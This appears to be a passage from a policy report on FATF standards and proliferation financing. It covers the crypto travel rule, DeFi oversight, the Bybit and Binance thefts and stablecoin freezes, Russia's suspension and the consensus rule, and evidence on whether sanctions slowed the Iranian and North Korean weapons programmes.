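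The note also applied Recommendation 16, the FATF's standard on payments, to exchanges. Banks already had to send the payer's and payee's identity with a transfer, and the same duty for exchanges is known as the travel rule. A country may set a threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros, below which exchanges must still send both parties' names and blockchain addresses but need not verify them unless something looks suspicious.

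In June 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 16 to improve the information that accompanies cross-border payments and to require tools against fraud and error. Countries have until the end of 2030 to prepare. When FATF (2026) consulted on guidance for banks and other payment firms, its president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, described the changes as new "travel rule" requirements, which makes them easy to confuse with the earlier requirements for crypto. The FATF has expected countries to apply the travel rule to crypto since 2019, so an exchange cannot cite the 2030 deadline as a reason to wait.

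### One transfer between two exchanges

Suppose Ana, a customer of an exchange in Lisbon, wants to send $5,000 in stablecoins to Ben, a customer of an exchange in Singapore. A stablecoin is a virtual asset whose issuer tries to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar.

1. Ana enters Ben's name and blockchain address. Her exchange verified her identity when she opened her account.
2. The Lisbon exchange finds out which company controls Ben's address and whether it is a suitable partner. The ledger does not show this, so the exchange has to ask or buy the information.
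3. It screens Ben's name and address against sanctions lists.
4. It sends the Singapore exchange Ana's name, her blockchain address and a further identifier, such as her home address or her date and place of birth. It adds Ben's name and blockchain address. This message travels through a private channel, before the coins or at the same time.
5. The Lisbon exchange releases the coins, and the ledger records the transfer.
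6. The Singapore exchange checks that no data are missing, compares Ben's name with its own records and screens Ana's name. If everything matches, it credits Ben's account.

If the names do not match, the Singapore exchange can ask for a correction, return the coins or report the transfer. Anyone can send coins to any address, so the exchange cannot stop them from arriving, but it can refuse to let Ben use them. Both exchanges keep the data for investigators.

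The procedure depends on having a regulated company at each end. If Ben's exchange were in a country without the travel rule, it might have no system for receiving the message, and the Lisbon exchange would have to decide whether to refuse the transfer.

### Self-held wallets, swaps and mixers

Ana could also move her coins to a wallet whose key she keeps herself. The Lisbon exchange can ask her about that wallet, but when she then pays Ben's self-held wallet from it, no company is involved and nobody has to identify either of them. In a survey for its July 2026 update on virtual assets, FATF (2026) found that 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated such direct transfers as high risk. Only 31 of 133 collected data on how common they were. FATF has tried to measure them itself, but analytics companies' figures differed too much for it to publish a reliable estimate.

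Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of financial services that run as software on a blockchain. A decentralised exchange, for instance, automatically swaps one coin for another from a shared pool. According to the FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), the standards apply to anyone with "control or sufficient influence" over the service, for example through the power to change its code, and to companies that facilitate trades through a website or app. They do not apply to the software itself. A service that nobody controls is outside the standards. If someone controls a service but supervisors cannot find out who, the FATF advises supervisors to treat the service for practical purposes as unregulated.

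The FATF found that many services that call themselves decentralised do have controllers. Governments have rarely looked for them. Of 142 jurisdictions, 132 had not identified a single service in their territory that fell under the standards, and only two had licensed or registered one. The task of finding them is smaller than these figures suggest, because 12 services account for more than 60 per cent of the money in decentralised finance (DeFi). Times of Oman's *FATF flags rising misuse of decentralised finance by criminals* (2026) reports that the FATF also wants regulated firms to avoid dealing with a DeFi service when they cannot do so in compliance with the standards, which resembles older advice to banks on correspondent accounts.

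Launderers also use bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another, and mixers, which pool many users' coins and pay them out again so that observers cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. A company that runs a mixer for customers is a virtual asset service provider and ought to check those customers. If the mixer is only software, supervisors have to ask whether anyone controls it, as they do with other DeFi services.

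### Adoption and enforcement

By 2026, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the FATF's question on the travel rule had passed a law to implement it, and another 11 were preparing one. The share with a law rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 83 per cent, partly because fewer jurisdictions answered. Only six more reported a law than the year before. The FATF did not ask governments that had not yet decided how to regulate the virtual asset sector, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in its network did not respond to the survey.

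Of the 91 jurisdictions with a travel rule law, 55 had never issued a finding or taken other supervisory action under it. Many of the laws are new, and supervisors may have started by explaining them to exchanges. But so far, exchanges in those 55 jurisdictions have faced little risk of being penalized for ignoring the rule.

Peer reviewers rate governments' compliance lower than governments rate their own in the survey. By April 2026, reviewers had assessed 149 jurisdictions on Recommendation 15 and rated 52 as compliant or largely compliant. Only 43 met or mostly met the requirements in the part covering customer checks and the travel rule. Some of these assessments predate recent laws, which explains part of the difference from the survey.

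A growing number of governments have prohibited crypto firms instead, 21 of them completely and 12 in part. The standards allow this, but the FATF warns that a prohibition is hard to enforce. Customers can still reach offshore exchanges online, and some of these exchanges advise them to disguise their location. Other offshore exchanges pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then trade through those accounts for their own clients. FinCEN had the same concern about "nested" accounts in the Banco Delta Asia case.

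The jurisdictions that the FATF considers important for virtual assets make up about 97 per cent of the global market, according to its press release (FATF, 2026). In October 2026 the FATF plenary decided to review such jurisdictions, with the first results due in June 2027 and a second batch in October 2027. The FATF has not published the names or the selection criteria, according to the Taiwanese news report *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (品傳媒, 2026).

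Focusing on hubs makes sense because a few supervisors can reach most licensed exchanges, but it would be more effective if hubs that failed faced consequences. Recommendation 15 is not among the six Recommendations whose grades could trigger a grey-list review under the 2024 thresholds, so a hub could get a poor grade on crypto alone and stay off the list. The FATF can still include crypto firms in the action plan of a country listed for other reasons, as it has done with the British Virgin Islands.

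### The theft from Bybit

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean operation that the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

Nearly all the stolen coins were ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The thieves moved them to their own addresses, swapped them for bitcoin and other coins, and spread the proceeds over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. Datta (2025) reports in *How Did Bybit Hackers Launder $1.39B in 10 Days* that they had moved all 499,000 ether within ten days, mainly through THORChain, a decentralised service for swapping coins between blockchains. By then the thieves had made the trail much longer, but they still had to turn most of the proceeds into ordinary money.

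Other companies froze only about $42 million, or 3 per cent, of the funds stolen from Bybit soon after the theft, and SecurityWeek found no sign of further recoveries in its early reports. Bybit offered 5 per cent of any recovered sum to whoever froze it and another 5 per cent to those who helped trace it. By mid-2025 the FATF put the recovered share at 3.8 per cent, according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*.

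The travel rule was almost irrelevant in those ten days because the thieves avoided services that would have asked who they were. Several kinds of company could have acted even so, and the FBI asked many of them to block the thieves' transactions:

- Stablecoin issuers can freeze their own tokens, but ether has no issuer.
- Exchanges can refuse or hold coins that come from a known address. The FBI published 51 addresses, and the thieves could create new ones in seconds.
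- Node operators run the servers through which many wallets send transactions to a blockchain. They can reject a transaction, but the sender can use another operator or set up a server.
- Swap services and bridges were the best placed, since the thieves needed them to leave Ethereum. THORChain handled $5.9 billion in trades over the period, including other users' business, and earned $5.5 million in fees.
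- Brokers who trade coins for cash outside exchanges come last in the chain. They meet their customers, so they may know more than anyone else about who receives the money, but many of them have no licence to lose.

THORChain faced much less risk than a bank would in keeping its fees, because it had no headquarters and no American correspondent account. The FBI's notice was also only a request. Governments could have pursued anyone who controlled the swap service, but they would first have had to prove who those people were.

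### The thefts of 2026

North Korean hackers stole $660 million in 2023 and $1.3 billion in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *$1.5B Bybit Hack is Linked to North Korea, FBI Says*. The MSMT counted at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, most of it from Bybit. With the three big cases of 2026, the total since the start of 2023 is about $10.5 billion. This leaves out the last quarter of 2025 and the smaller thefts of 2026. It also overstates what North Korea could spend, because it includes frozen coins and doesn't subtract launderers' fees.

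| Victim | Date | Stolen | Frozen or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | February 2025 | $1.5 billion | 3.8% recovered by mid-2025 |
| Drift Protocol | April 2026 | $285 million | No figure |
| KelpDAO | April 2026 | $292 million | About $75 million frozen (26%) |
| Binance | October 2026 | $6.3 billion | $2.85 billion frozen by late November (about 44%) |

Drift and KelpDAO are DeFi services. The attackers tricked people at Drift into approving transactions in advance, created a token that the software accepted as valuable collateral, and used it to withdraw real assets in about 12 minutes. At KelpDAO, they exploited a bridge that relied on a single verifier. They sent the KelpDAO money that was not frozen through THORChain, which they could still use 14 months after the Bybit theft.

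The attack on Binance, the world's largest exchange, was more than four times as large as the one on Bybit. On 29 October 2026 hackers emptied its online wallets on ten blockchains, most of them within about 20 minutes. According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, Binance suspects that they got in through an engineer's laptop. They had used coins from Tornado Cash, a mixer, to prepare the attack. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor within two days and expected the group to launder the proceeds through DeFi and instant swap services. Binance promised to reimburse its customers in full, so the loss will fall mainly on the company.

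### Freezes by stablecoin issuers

This time a large part of the stolen money was in stablecoins. Issuers such as Tether and Circle build their tokens so that they can blacklist an address, after which the tokens there stay visible on the ledger but cannot move. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Tether's total later passed $1.5 billion, according to Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026).

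An issuer can freeze its tokens in any wallet in the world, including one whose key is in Pyongyang, without cooperation from local authorities. No bank has an equivalent power, because a bank can freeze only the accounts on its own books and has to ask another bank for help once money has moved there.

The operators of some blockchain networks can also intervene. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) describes how the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, moved stolen assets without the thieves' key. (The council is unrelated to the UN body.) The intervention supports the FATF's argument that systems described as decentralised often have someone in charge, and may make it harder for Arbitrum's operators to tell a government that they have no control.

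The issuers could not freeze bitcoin or ether. The thieves held about $2.4 billion in the two currencies shortly after the attack. By 22 November, linked wallets still contained $2.35 billion, and the thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin through a form of mixing, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Binance had not confirmed how much it had recovered. Returning frozen money to its owner can take a legal process, but the freeze is what matters for nonproliferation because it immediately keeps the money from the thief.

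Thirty-seven minutes is too short for a hearing, and a mistaken freeze could leave an honest trader without funds. The owner of a self-held wallet may have no contract with the issuer and no obvious way to appeal. Recommendation 7 at least requires governments to provide a procedure for people whose money a bank has frozen by mistake. According to A&O Shearman's *FATF Targeted Report On Stablecoins And Unhosted Wallets*, only a limited number of jurisdictions have rules specifically for stablecoin companies. Much therefore depends on the policies of a few issuers.

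Criminals have also begun to adapt. The Cambodian group Huione, which FinCEN barred from American correspondent accounts in 2025, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. After an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. Exchanges can make such a coin less useful by refusing to trade it, but a launderer who holds it for only a few hours between two other coins needs few people to accept it.

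### Iran's exchanges and stablecoins

Unlike North Korea's hackers, Iran earns money from trade and has to pay foreign suppliers, who usually want dollars or a close substitute. According to the FATF, Iranian proliferation networks have used bridges and mixers to hide transfers, but still rely mostly on ordinary exchanges and stablecoin payments.

In principle, this makes Iran more vulnerable to the rules, because exchanges must identify their customers and apply the travel rule, and issuers can freeze stablecoins. The FATF's countermeasures against Iran have also covered crypto firms since February 2026. Japanese law already requires exchanges to apply stricter checks to certain transactions connected with Iran or North Korea, 品傳媒 reports.

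An exchange has much the same difficulty as a bank. Suppose an Iranian drone maker buys motors through a trading company in a third country, and the company pays in stablecoins from its account at a licensed exchange. The travel rule message correctly names the trading company and the seller, and neither is on a sanctions list. The FATF also reports that sanctions evaders in general are moving from domestic exchanges to offshore intermediaries and brokers, some of whom will not ask for the names.

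### Does a public ledger make enforcement easier?

Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing, compared the Binance attack to a bank robbery "at the speed of the Internet". But he told the Associated Press that investigators could also trace the money in real time (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026).

When coins are stolen, an investigator who knows where they started can follow them across the ledger without a court order or a foreign government's help, whereas each bank that served the Pan Systems network saw only its own customer's payments. A known starting point also reduces the false alarms that overwhelm bank screening, because an exchange can look for particular coins instead of behaviour that thousands of honest traders share. North Korean launderers mix stolen coins with other people's to reduce this advantage.

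The Bybit theft shows how little tracing achieves by itself. The FBI and the public could watch the stolen ether move, yet the recovered share stayed below 4 per cent. After the Binance theft, companies and network operators froze about 44 per cent of the money. The ledger was no more public in that case, but much of the money was in assets that a company or a council could block, and they used the ledger to identify which addresses to block.

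The $2.85 billion frozen after the Binance theft is more than 100 times what Macau froze at Banco Delta Asia. But the same technology let the thieves take $6.3 billion, so the larger freeze does not show that crypto is safer than banking. According to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026), Redbord expects further recoveries to depend on finding the money at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure it. The exchanges' compliance staff, and the supervisors who rarely enforce the travel rule, will strongly influence whether that happens.

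Ordinary trade payments offer no such starting point, because no victim reports a crime when a trading company pays for drone motors, and the transfer looks like millions of others on the ledger. To stop the payment, an exchange would have to know who is behind the company, and blockchains do not record that.

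## Russia's suspension and the consensus rule

The FATF can ask banks and crypto exchanges everywhere to treat a country as high-risk only after its members agree to list that country. They have not agreed to list Russia over its war in Ukraine. On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion, they suspended Russia's membership instead. Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia's task force membership* (2023) notes that the FATF had never suspended a member before.

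The suspension statement, which FATF (2024) republished a year later, says that Russia's actions "unacceptably run counter to the FATF core principles" of promoting the security, safety and integrity of the financial system. FATF also accuses Russia of violating the commitment to cooperation and mutual respect that underlies members' agreement to apply the standards. The statement mentions reports of arms trade with countries under UN sanctions and cyberattacks from Russian territory but does not claim that Russia's anti-money-laundering laws are inadequate.

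### What Russia lost and kept

In June 2022 the FATF stripped Russia of its leadership roles and its part in decisions, and it added further limits that October. The later suspension also excluded Russia from meetings. *FATF explains why it has not blacklisted Russia* (O'Donoghue, 2025) quotes Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then the FATF's president, as saying that Russia was "isolated from the work that we do".

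Russia still has to apply the FATF's standards and pay its contributions. It also kept its rights in the Eurasian Group, the FATF's regional body for Russia and several of its neighbours. Russia's financial monitoring agency noted in June 2024 that Russia held the group's presidency, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024). Regional bodies may attend the FATF plenary, but the suspension statement does not say whether a Russian official could represent the group there.

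The suspension required nothing of banks, and the FATF asked governments only to "remain vigilant" about risks arising from the war. A blacklisting, by contrast, would have required firms in Britain to apply enhanced due diligence to every customer established in Russia, under the rule that HM Treasury describes. China and India probably let the suspension pass because it cost their banks and traders nothing.

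### Ukraine's requests

Ukraine is not a FATF member, but its officials attend the plenary under the quota of MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering committee (SFMS, *The FATF Plenary confirmed further suspension of Russia's membership*). Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia since April 2022 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again*, 2024). It argues that Russia trades arms and fuel with North Korea, buys Iranian drones and has linked its banking system with Iran's (Ukrinform, *Ukraine reacts to FATF failing to blacklist Russia*). Ukraine's Ministry of Finance also says that Russian crypto exchanges have processed money for terrorist and criminal organisations (*Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia*).

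The FATF has not put Russia on either list:

- **2023.** The FATF left Russia off the blacklist at its first meetings after the suspension. The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine objected but conceded that consensus was difficult across such a broad membership. That October the FATF again took no action, as Mind.ua's *FATF has once again ignored Ukraine's demand* reports.
- **February 2024.** The FATF warned of Russia's "growing financial connectivity" with countries under countermeasures and of proliferation financing risks, but did not list it.
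- **October 2024.** Members discussed a Ukrainian proposal to blacklist Russia and did not agree.
- **2025 and 2026.** The FATF kept confirming the suspension, most recently in the outcomes that FATF published in June 2026. On 30 October 2026 the blacklist was again unchanged, according to Newsroom America.

### Who objected in October 2024

No member has publicly taken responsibility for blocking the proposal. The best account is a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reproduced in Comsure's *Russia FATF's 'blacklisting' rejected by China, India and others* (2024). Three of the sources named China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa as opponents, and two added Brazil. One said members had postponed the proposal to gather more evidence. The FATF declined to comment.

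Ilya Shumanov, a former director of Transparency International Russia, gave a similar account in Ukrainian News' *Russia not included in "black list" of FATF*. His unnamed source at the plenary said that Gulf countries and the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, had resisted. Ukrainska Pravda notes that the plenary coincided with a BRICS summit in Kazan, Russia. Governments at the summit would have found it awkward to blacklist their host that week, but the members' positions did not change after the summit.

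The opponents' reasons are even less certain than their names. The Reuters sources mention only a request for more evidence. Ukraine's finance ministry had alleged in 2023 that Russia was blackmailing members. It said Moscow had threatened to change commercial and defence arrangements with India and had appealed to China and Saudi Arabia to protect their trade with Russia. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, has an interest in this explanation, but all three countries do have valuable trade with Russia to lose.

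The official explanations are more technical. The Russian state news agency TASS asserts in *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* that the FATF found no objective reasons to list Russia. De Anda said only that suspension and listing were independent processes, and that a listing follows from deficiencies in a country's financial system.

### How members reach consensus

A review group first examines the country and makes a recommendation to the plenary, which meets in private and does not count votes. The president looks for a decision that no member will keep opposing. If some members object, the others can soften the text, postpone the matter or drop it. Ukrainian officials have said that countries "voted against" listing Russia, but FATF members can object without casting a recorded vote.

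Consensus cannot mean that every member agrees. Russia was still a full member in June 2022, when the FATF removed it from decision-making, and it is hard to believe that Moscow consented. The FATF can evidently proceed without the agreement of the country concerned. It would find it harder to override several large members objecting together, since it depends on their governments to carry out what it asks.

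The FATF would find it difficult to blacklist a large trading economy because many members would share the cost. Suppose an Indian refinery pays for Russian oil every week. If Russia were on the blacklist, India's government would have to tell banks to check each payment more closely, and some banks would refuse the business. The refinery would complain to the Indian finance ministry, which helps decide India's position in the FATF. Hardly any company outside North Korea would lobby its government over that country's listing.

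Size and FATF membership do not always protect a country from grey-listing, however. The FATF grey-listed South Africa on the day it suspended Russia, as Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war* reports. In October 2023 the grey list also included Türkiye, another member, and the United Arab Emirates, a major financial centre. But those countries had done badly in their mutual evaluations and agreed to action plans. Russia's last full evaluation, from 2019, did not lead to a review, so its friends could oppose a listing without defending a bad report.

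The FATF's rules let a member or regional body nominate a country for review over specific risks, whatever the country's technical grades. The FATF described such risks in February 2024, and its members could have chosen to act on them.

Russia's history with the FATF suggests how much membership matters. The FATF put Russia on its first blacklist in June 2000 over weak laws against money laundering, and took it off in 2002. Russia was not yet a member then, and neither were China, India, Saudi Arabia or South Africa.

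### Myanmar's deadlines

The FATF has repeatedly postponed a decision on countermeasures against Myanmar, even though Myanmar has a small economy and is not a FATF member, which should make it much easier to punish than Russia. In October 2025 the FATF said it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by February 2026, according to the Security Bureau. In February it moved the date to June, and in June to October. On 30 October it moved the date to February 2027, as the Burmese broadcaster DVB (2026) reports. The FATF still asks only for enhanced due diligence.

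These deadlines are easy to extend because the FATF promised only to "consider" countermeasures, and only if there was no further progress. Even modest progress was therefore enough to avoid that step. In its June statement, the FATF credited Myanmar with using financial intelligence more, investigating cross-border money laundering and confiscating more criminal assets. It still wanted better analysis by the financial intelligence unit, and investigations and prosecutions that matched the country's risks.

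The FATF was less patient with Iran than with Myanmar. It restored all countermeasures against Iran 25 months after Iran's action plan expired, but has waited more than five years since Myanmar's plan expired in September 2021. In 2019, the FATF had told Iran exactly which laws to enact by each date, which left less room to count partial progress.

Myanmar also has advocates inside the FATF. AsiaOne's *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a senior Japanese official and another person familiar with the matter. Japanese companies kept a large presence in Myanmar after the 2021 coup, and the official said that removing the country from the blacklist would make business easier and help the economy recover. The second source said that at least one other major Asian country also wanted Myanmar removed. The FATF's secretariat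 said only that the discussions were confidential.

Japan wanted Myanmar off the blacklist and so probably did not support countermeasures, but the report does not show that it blocked them. Myanmar also stayed on the list. Under the consensus rule, members who think Myanmar has done too little can keep it there, while its supporters can resist anything harsher. Slow but real progress by Myanmar would produce the same outcome, and outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

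Vietnam, which is on the grey list, may be another test in February 2027. According to FIN-FSA, the FATF expressed "significant concern" in October about Vietnam's pace and said it would consider next steps if Vietnam did not tangibly improve by the next plenary. Vietnam trades far more with FATF members than Myanmar does.

### Authority and reach

The main argument for consensus is that the FATF has no legal power, so its lists have an effect only if governments and banks accept them. When China and India have accepted a decision, their regulators have little excuse to ignore it. If Western members could outvote them, the two countries might refuse to apply the list or draw up a rival one, leaving a bank in Mumbai to choose between two sets of high-risk countries.

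Consensus also makes a listing harder to dismiss as Western policy. The 2020 decision to restore countermeasures against Iran carried more weight because China and Russia took part in it. If the FATF had listed Russia over the objections of five large economies, their banks would have seen the listing as another American or European sanction, and many of them had already decided how to treat those sanctions.

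Critics respond that the lists then reach only countries with few influential allies. After the October 2024 plenary, Tom Keatinge, who directs RUSI's centre for finance and security, called the FATF "fractured in matters of geopolitics" in RUSI's *Ukraine rails against decision to exclude Russia from anti-money laundering blacklist* (2024). The blacklist supports his view, since none of the three countries on it is an FATF member or a large economy, but the grey list doesn't, because it has included large financial centres and FATF members whose evaluations went badly.

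The criticism is therefore strongest where a listing would serve a security purpose. Members have accepted that a peer review can embarrass them, but many will not let the FATF judge their partners' wars or weapons deals. The same reluctance helped keep the definition of proliferation financing narrow. This is a serious limit for nonproliferation. A country that gives North Korea banking services can do more harm than one with poor customer checks, but if that country is also a major oil exporter, the FATF will find it much harder to list.

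### Comparison with the Security Council

Both bodies let governments protect their partners, and in both an objection usually leaves earlier decisions in place. The differences are considerable:

| | Security Council | FATF plenary |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can block** | Any one of five permanent members | Potentially any member, though a lone objector may not succeed |
| **What the public learns** | Who voted against | Officially nothing |
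| **A member accused of wrongdoing** | A permanent member can veto measures against itself | The others can exclude it |
| **A decision, once made** | Binds every UN member | Asks governments to act |

A public veto puts some pressure on the country that casts it. When Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's Panel of Experts on North Korea, everyone knew which country was to blame. A country that objects in the FATF rarely has to defend itself, because its name comes out only if another delegate talks to a journalist. Privacy also has an advantage, because a government can drop an objection without embarrassment if it never stated it in public.

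Many more members can block a decision in the FATF than in the UN Security Council. Of the five countries that reportedly opposed listing Russia, only China has a Security Council veto. But the FATF was able to suspend Russia, which the UN cannot realistically do. Under Article 5 of the UN Charter, the Security Council must first recommend a suspension, and Russia would veto that.

### Acting without consensus

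Governments that want to go further can act outside the FATF. In February 2024 the FATF acknowledged that many members were taking their own "proactive measures" against the risks from Russia. Its 2025 report on evasion schemes includes cases in which companies evaded national sanctions on Russia, but states that the FATF does not endorse those sanctions. This wording lets banks learn from the cases without requiring China or India to endorse the sanctions.

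The European Union has gone furthest towards making up for the lack of an FATF listing of Russia. *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes the European Commission's mandate to identify high-risk countries itself, and in December 2025 the Commission added Russia to its list. EU banks must now apply enhanced due diligence to business involving Russia, as they would if the FATF had blacklisted it, but banks in Dubai and Mumbai have no such duty.

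The EU listing may also affect people who have left Russia. *Європейські банки позбуваються російських клієнтів* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Daily News, reports that European banks are increasingly blocking accounts and checking customers with Russian passports. A passport is a poor indicator of the risk the Commission identified, since a Russian exile in Berlin may have no financial ties to Russia, and a company that supplies Russia's arms industry can have a director of any nationality.

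## Did financial measures slow the weapons programmes?

Financial measures could affect a weapons programme in four main ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Channel | How it would work | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Denial** | A bank refuses a payment and the programme never gets the part | Cancelled orders, idle machines, engineers using worse parts |
| **Cost** | The programme gets the part but pays more for it | Higher commissions for middlemen, and other purchases given up |
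| **Leverage** | The government accepts limits on its weapons in return for financial relief | A government that asks for relief and gives something up to get it |
| **Exposure** | Payment records lead investigators to the buyers | Seizures, arrests and sanctions that began with a bank's report |

Jim Walsh of MIT drew similar distinctions in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016), where he and John Park of Harvard presented their study of North Korean procurement. Walsh also listed punishment and regime change as possible aims of sanctions. A government that only wants to punish may be satisfied with sanctions that have no effect on weapons.

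These channels can work against each other. A bank that closes a front company's account may prevent one purchase, but investigators can then no longer see the next one. A programme that grew under sanctions might have grown faster without them, so its growth alone doesn't show whether they slowed it.

### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran's nuclear programme is easier to measure than most because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counted its equipment and material for years. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent.

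The table sets approximate figures from IAEA reports, and the limits in the 2015 deal, against the financial pressure on Iran.

| Period | Financial pressure | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2008 to late 2013 | UN, American and EU sanctions tightened, and the FATF called for countermeasures | Working centrifuges rose from about 3,800 to about 10,000, and the stock of low-enriched uranium gas from 0.6 to about 7 tonnes |
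| January 2016 to May 2018 | The nuclear deal lifted most nuclear sanctions, and the FATF suspended its countermeasures in June 2016 | The deal allowed about 5,000 working centrifuges and 0.3 tonnes of low-enriched gas |
| May 2018 to June 2025 | American sanctions returned, and the FATF fully restored its countermeasures in 2020 | Iran exceeded the limits from mid-2019 and began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021 |

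Iran's nuclear programme grew under sanctions and shrank when they were eased. But Iran received this relief because it had agreed to shrink the programme, so the table does not show that lifting sanctions makes a country give up centrifuges.

The case that pressure brought Iran to the deal rests mainly on events in 2012 and 2013. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil, American sanctions deterred other buyers, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting sanctions eased. Five months later his government accepted an interim agreement that limited enrichment and released some of Iran's frozen oil money in instalments. Under the final deal, Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. It is very unlikely that Iran would have made these concessions to get sanctions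 lifted if its government did not care about them.

Sceptics reply that Iran more than doubled its working centrifuges during five years of tightening sanctions and began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in 2010. Each new centrifuge also gave its negotiators more to trade. American and Iranian officials were talking secretly in Oman before Rouhani's election, and the United States made a large concession by accepting that Iran could keep enriching uranium.

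Both arguments can be right. Sanctions did not stop the programme from expanding, but they gave Western governments something to offer in return for cutting it. Walsh similarly described bargaining sanctions as chips to remove when the other side makes concessions. The agreement then stopped the expansion.

The years after 2018 support this reading. The United States restored its sanctions although evidence showed that Iran was still complying with the deal, according to Nicholas Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Center for a New American Security, 2019). Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and then began to exceed them. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The IAEA estimates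 that about 42 kilograms of this uranium, enriched further, could be enough for one bomb, so the stockpile could be enough for about ten.

The renewed sanctions were never fully enforced, since China continued to buy Iranian oil, and stricter enforcement might have produced another deal. But the Iranian government had less reason to offer concessions again after its first ones went unrewarded.

### Sabotage and air strikes

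Sanctions were one of several attempts to slow Iran's nuclear programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Assassins killed several nuclear scientists, and explosions hit Natanz in 2020 and 2021. A fall in the number of working centrifuges in any of these periods could therefore reflect sabotage rather than a shortage of imported parts.

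Sabotage can also make a programme grow. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent within days of the explosion at Natanz in April 2021. An analyst who compared only sanctions and uranium stocks would wrongly attribute that whole step to financial pressure.

Such a comparison has been almost impossible since June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that a 12-day Israeli and American bombing campaign that month destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, except one at Isfahan that inspectors have never visited. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

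Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, Associated Press, 2026) reports that they have been unable to verify the stock of near weapons-grade uranium since the June 2025 strikes. If Iran's enrichment has stalled, the bombing explains it better than the UN asset freezes, which were reinstated three months later. A real test of the financial measures would be whether Iran can import what it needs to rebuild its plants, but outsiders would need access to the sites to see the result.

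### North Korea's tests

North Korea does not let inspectors in, so tests are the most visible measure of its progress. The Security Council tightened its sanctions repeatedly as the tests continued:

| Year | Nuclear and missile tests | UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | First nuclear test in October | First sanctions over a nuclear test, in October |
| 2009 | Satellite launch in April, second nuclear test in May | New resolution in June |
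| 2012 to 2013 | Satellite launches in April and December, third nuclear test in February | New resolutions in January and March 2013 |
| 2016 | Fourth nuclear test in January, fifth in September | Resolutions 2270 and 2321 |
| 2017 | First intercontinental missiles in July, sixth and largest nuclear test in September | Several resolutions, the last in December |

The sanctions did not stop the tests. The Council usually acted after a test, so more tests would have produced more resolutions even if the resolutions had no effect. The table therefore does not show that the sanctions caused the tests.

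Walsh told the Brookings audience that North Korea's tests had increased in number, variety and sophistication while diplomats called each new round of sanctions the strongest yet. CNAS (2017) cites nuclear expert David Albright's estimate that North Korea had 13 to 30 nuclear weapons at the end of 2016. Another expert, Siegfried Hecker, thought the country could produce enough material for about seven more each year. North Korea makes its plutonium and enriched uranium at home, so financial measures can deny it only the imported equipment and materials that its factories need.

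### Better-paid middlemen

Park and Walsh studied only sanctions meant to keep weapons-related goods from North Korea. Over three years, they interviewed defectors who had worked for North Korea's state trading companies, which buy goods abroad for the regime. The summary in the Belfer Center's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* concludes that these sanctions had not worked and had in some ways improved the country's ability to buy such goods.

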